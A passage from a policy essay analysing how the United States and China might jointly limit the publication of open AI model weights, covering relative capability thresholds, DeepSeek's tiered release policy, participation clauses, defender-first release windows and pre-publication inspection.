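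The experiment may understate the effect of uncertainty about the size of the harm. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 that a fair share cost, so no student had reason to think the catastrophe was worth risking. Two governments may disagree about whether the harm exceeds the gain, and a low estimate by either one is enough to make both release. In other respects the experiment may understate the chances of cooperation, since its players met once in groups of ten, while two governments deal with each other repeatedly and can see every release.

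A rough estimate of the capability threshold may still be useful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments on group cooperation and concludes that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

### A margin above the best public model

A relative threshold allows a release if the model isn't far beyond what people can already download, which fits the idea of marginal risk. No one has to determine the capability level at which models become dangerous. The ratchet applies here too, because each permitted release raises the limit for the next one. With a margin of 5 points and a new release every two months, the limit could rise by 30 points in a year.

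The parties could slow the rise in the limit by using an older baseline. If no new model could score more than 5 points above the best model that was public a year earlier, the limit would rise by at most 5 points a year, however often firms released models. This rule would hold back ordinary releases as well as dangerous ones, unless it applied only to tests of specific dangerous abilities.

DeepSeek adopted a version of the relative threshold on December 3, 2026, when it published a policy on four risks it calls systemic: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company places each new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other developers' models in each risk area. The Russian edition of Inc. magazine describes the tiers as follows.

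| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the best open models | standard checks |
| L2 | level with or above the best open models, below the best closed ones | further assessment and approval by an ethics committee; the company may publish in stages |
| L3 | level with or above the best closed models | proof of a sufficient safety margin |

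DeepSeek may still publish an L3 model if its analysis confirms a safety margin and it documents this internally, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Otherwise it can delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability. Approval for hosted access doesn't cover release of the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), and DeepSeek plans to test the models it might publish without its online service's protections.

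Comparing models separately in each area is better than ranking them overall, since a model can be mediocre in general and excellent at hacking. But the best closed models, most of which are American, define the top tier, so each stronger hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic raises the L3 threshold for DeepSeek's models. If open models stay several months behind closed ones, few of DeepSeek's models would reach that tier, and the ethics committee's judgement on L2 models will matter more. Outsiders can't check that judgement, because the committee and the records are internal.

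China's draft export rule also contains a relative test, since one of its criteria for requiring a licence is that a model ranks among the world's top ten. As the field advances, a model could drop out of the top ten and no longer meet that criterion without becoming any less dangerous.

Under an agreed margin, the state with the strongest unpublished models has the most to gain by cheating. That state is currently the United States, although its leading laboratories already keep their best weights private for commercial reasons. Chinese firms could publish most of what they train. Anyone could detect a breach by testing the new model against the previous best, though the same measurement problems as before would apply.

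An outsider's release causes more trouble under a limit that rises with the strongest public model than under a fixed limit. One strong model from a third country would immediately raise the limit for both states, and so would a leak. If somebody stole the weights of GPT-6 Astra and posted them online, a rule that counted every public model would allow both countries to publish models of that strength. The parties would have to decide in advance whether stolen weights count, but attackers could use the stolen model either way.

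### A rule that applies only once the other side joins

A participation threshold sets when a rule takes effect and can be combined with any of the other designs. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states accounting for at least two thirds of global consumption of them. For open weights, the simplest threshold would bring a rule into effect only once both the United States and China had joined.

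The table applies such a clause to the earlier examples, where a release causes harm of 6 in the assurance game and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Situation | Payoff to a state if h = 6 | Payoff to a state if h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other state doesn't join, and both publish | −5.5 | −1.5 |
| Both join and both withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Both join, and this state publishes anyway | −2 | 2 |
| Both join, and only the other publishes | −8 | −4 |

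When the harm is 6, a state that withholds on trust risks ending up with −8, so it needs to be at least 56 percent sure that its rival will withhold too. The participation clause removes most of that risk because it doesn't bind a state unless its rival joins. If the rival stays out, the state gets the −5.5 it would have got anyway. If the rival joins, both prefer to keep the rule, because publishing alone brings −2 instead of 0. Joining therefore leaves a state no worse off, and the fear of being the only one to withhold no longer deters it.

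When the harm is 2, joining is just as safe, so both governments might accept the rule. But even with the clause, each can still gain 2 by publishing while the other withholds, so a prisoner's dilemma also needs a penalty for cheating, either from outside or through the other government's later releases. When the harm is 0.3, neither government joins, because both do better when models are open.

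An American president could sign an agreement that a court later blocked, leaving Beijing bound by a rule that American firms could ignore. The participation clause would be safer if it counted a state as a participant only while that state had a domestic rule against publication in force. Any third state could check this by reading the law.

### Who else would have to join

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind developers in other countries, such as Mistral in Paris. Mistral's models were the most popular base for new derivatives in late 2023, and in September 2023 a research institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open models. Neither developer now competes with the best Chinese models, but a developer outside the two countries may do so again, and many governments want a national model.

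The chance of an outside release can undo an agreement before the release happens. Take the case with harm of 6, and suppose both states will publish if an outsider does. If the chance of that is p, each state expects −5.5p by keeping the rule and −2 by breaking it first. Keeping the rule is better only while p is below about 36 percent. Above that level the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, since each state would like both to hold back but does better by publishing first. If the agreement had no exit clause, and both states had to go on withholding after the outsider's release, the limit would fall to 25 percent. (The calculation assumes that a state which has already published loses nothing more when the outsider follows.)

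The parties could set the participation threshold so that the rule takes effect only when every country able to build such a model has joined. That would lower p but give each of those countries a veto. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it.

Trade penalties are another way to bring outsiders in. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. When the loss from such restrictions exceeds the gain from free riding, every country wants to join, as long as it expects the others to join too. The United States and China could deny chips, cloud contracts or market access to a country whose firms publish models above the limit.

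Carrying out such a threat would hurt American businesses. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* quotes the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who says Chinese open models handle more than a third of companies' AI use on the OpenRouter marketplace, so banning them would be disruptive. A ban on a smaller supplier's models would hurt less, but that supplier would have less reason to comply if most of its customers were elsewhere. The article argues that without security guarantees the two countries may end up banning each other's models anyway. If Washington already excludes Chinese models on general security grounds, it can't offer access as a reward for withholding the dangerous ones.

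### A defender-first window

A delay rule allows the weights to be released but postpones the release to reduce the harm. During a defender-first window, selected defenders use the model to find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers can download it. This resembles normal practice in software security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the vendor time to repair it before publishing the details.

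Commey's Proposition 5 gives the chance that a window delivers a real head start. The defenders must finish deploying their protection before the weights become public and before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute elsewhere. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

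The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries in a race without a time limit. The bracketed term is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's example, the deployment rate is 0.5 per year and the substitution rate is 4 per year, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then succeeds with a probability of 0.110, and a window that never closed would raise this only to 0.111. The table applies the same formula to other windows and to Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries.

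| Length of the window | Slow defenders, fast adversaries | Commey's baseline rates |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1% | 7% |
| 3 months | 8% | 42% |
| 1 year | 11% | 70% |
| No end | 11% | 72% |

Kimi K3's weights were published eleven days after its hosted launch. Even with quick defenders and slow adversaries, a window that short would rarely be enough. Extending it helps only up to a point, and when adversaries are fast, money spent on helping defenders works better than waiting. In Commey's example, the one-year window would succeed 33 percent of the time if defenders worked four times as fast. Commey therefore recommends ending a window when defenders reach certain milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a fixed date.

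In his full model with the baseline inputs, the best window lasts 1.72 years. He warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. It would also suit a government badly, since open models lose users to newer ones within months, so a model published 20 months late would attract few developers.

A state has some reason to run a short window without any agreement. Suppose that its firm has the only comparable model, that each month of delay loses 1 unit of benefit from adoption, and that the model would do 6 units of harm. Suppose also that the share of this harm a window prevents equals its chance of success at the baseline rates. The state then does better by waiting than by publishing at once if the window is shorter than about seven weeks. If the model would do 10 units of harm, the limit is about six months, so a more dangerous model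 can justify a longer window even for a selfish state. If the rival also has a finished model, the state gains even less by breaking an agreed window, because the rival can publish within days and end its lead.

Z.ai gave organizations something like a repair window in August 2026, when it warned them about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. On July 14, the White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with the help of AI and passes them to those who can repair them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly repairs happen.

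Outsiders can see when the weights are released, but they can't easily tell whether the firm gave defenders the model beforehand or whether the defenders used the time. A foreign release during the window also shortens the head start. If other developers' releases add 1 a year to the adversaries' rate in the baseline case, the chance that a one-year window succeeds falls from 70 to 56 percent. Neither state can easily check how the other uses its window, and either state's releases can shorten the other's head start, so windows that open and close at different times would undermine each other.

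Governments would also have to agree on whose defenders get the model early. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos, has grown to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and they think it politically impossible for Washington to put such access on the agenda. If an American firm gave defenders early access in this way and then published the weights, Chinese hospitals and banks would get the model on the same day as the attackers. The early access would reduce harm to the United States but do little to reduce harm to China. The two sides could share the software flaws they find instead of the models, though each might prefer to keep some flaws for its own spies.

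### Checking a model before publication

Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are unusually easy to verify because researchers anywhere can download a model and test whether it meets a standard, without special equipment or having to trust the developer. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models in this way, and a Chinese think tank with government ties has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. This is an advantage over closed models, but these tests happen after the weights are published, too late to prevent a breach of a rule against publication.

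Inspectors could do the same tests earlier if developers had to offer hosted access for a minimum period before publishing weights. The eleven days of hosted access before K3's weights were published were enough for AISI and CAISI to test it. This practice isn't standard, though. Commey gives the dates of five well-known releases, and three of them (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss) came with weights on the day of the announcement. The weights for GPT-2's largest version came 264 days after the announcement. A rule requiring 60 days of hosted access would be simple to check because both dates are public, but if a firm broke it, the weights could not be recalled.

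Ordinary hosted access is also a weak test because testers see the model together with the developer's filters, and the developer could later publish different weights. Inspectors would need access without filters and permission to fine-tune the model, ideally on the developer's own machines so that no copy leaves the building. The developer could also give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, so that anyone could check that the published file is the one the inspectors tested. Neither government would want to show the other its best hacking tests, so each might run its own and report only whether the model passed.

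A limit on training would avoid the problem of late discovery, since inspectors could act before a dangerous model exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in training and verify the caps by tracking AI chips. But the caps would stop hosted models along with open ones. American laboratories that make their money from hosted access would lose far more under a training limit than under a rule on weights, so a training limit would be harder to agree on, even though it would be easier to verify.

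### What people have proposed

Several writers have suggested that the United States and China discuss limits on models, but few deal with weights specifically. Loke and Casper come closest, proposing a bilateral working group of policy and technical experts that would share concerns and good practice, and could later produce common standards for high-risk open-weight models and possibly red lines. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees room for the two countries to converge on test methods, risk categories, expectations about testing before deployment and "responsible release practices". She also proposes a joint technical group. Neither proposal specifies a score, a margin or a waiting period.

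*Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives more detail on how a standard could work, though it isn't about a bargain between the two powers. It proposes tiers of openness, with publication allowed only when a developer can demonstrate that it is safe enough, and recommends that government AI safety institutes develop the risk thresholds and test methods. The developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that supports specific claims with evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is appropriate because publication can't be reversed.

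MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, oppose negotiated limits for now. They reject a suggestion by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks aim for modest constraints on both countries' AI. They also think that Paul Triolo's idea of agreed red lines on cyber operations and biosecurity goes too far for the next phase. They would exclude open-source policy from the talks entirely, because almost all of China's models are open and Beijing would see any pressure on them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Such pressure would also contradict Washington's own support for open models. They want "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side adopts safety measures because it considers them worthwhile, without making them conditional on the other. A July essay from the Carnegie Endowment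 (2026) similarly argues that identical commitments matter much less than both countries getting better at safety.

MacCarthy and Schonander's political judgement is plausible, but parallel action can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 2, a state that withholds unconditionally while its rival publishes receives a payoff of −4, and the rival has no reason to stop. Unconditional steps work for measures that benefit a state whatever its rival does, such as better testing or giving defenders access to a model a few weeks before its release. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that release restrictions might eventually enter the talks, once the two governments have rebuilt a minimum of trust.
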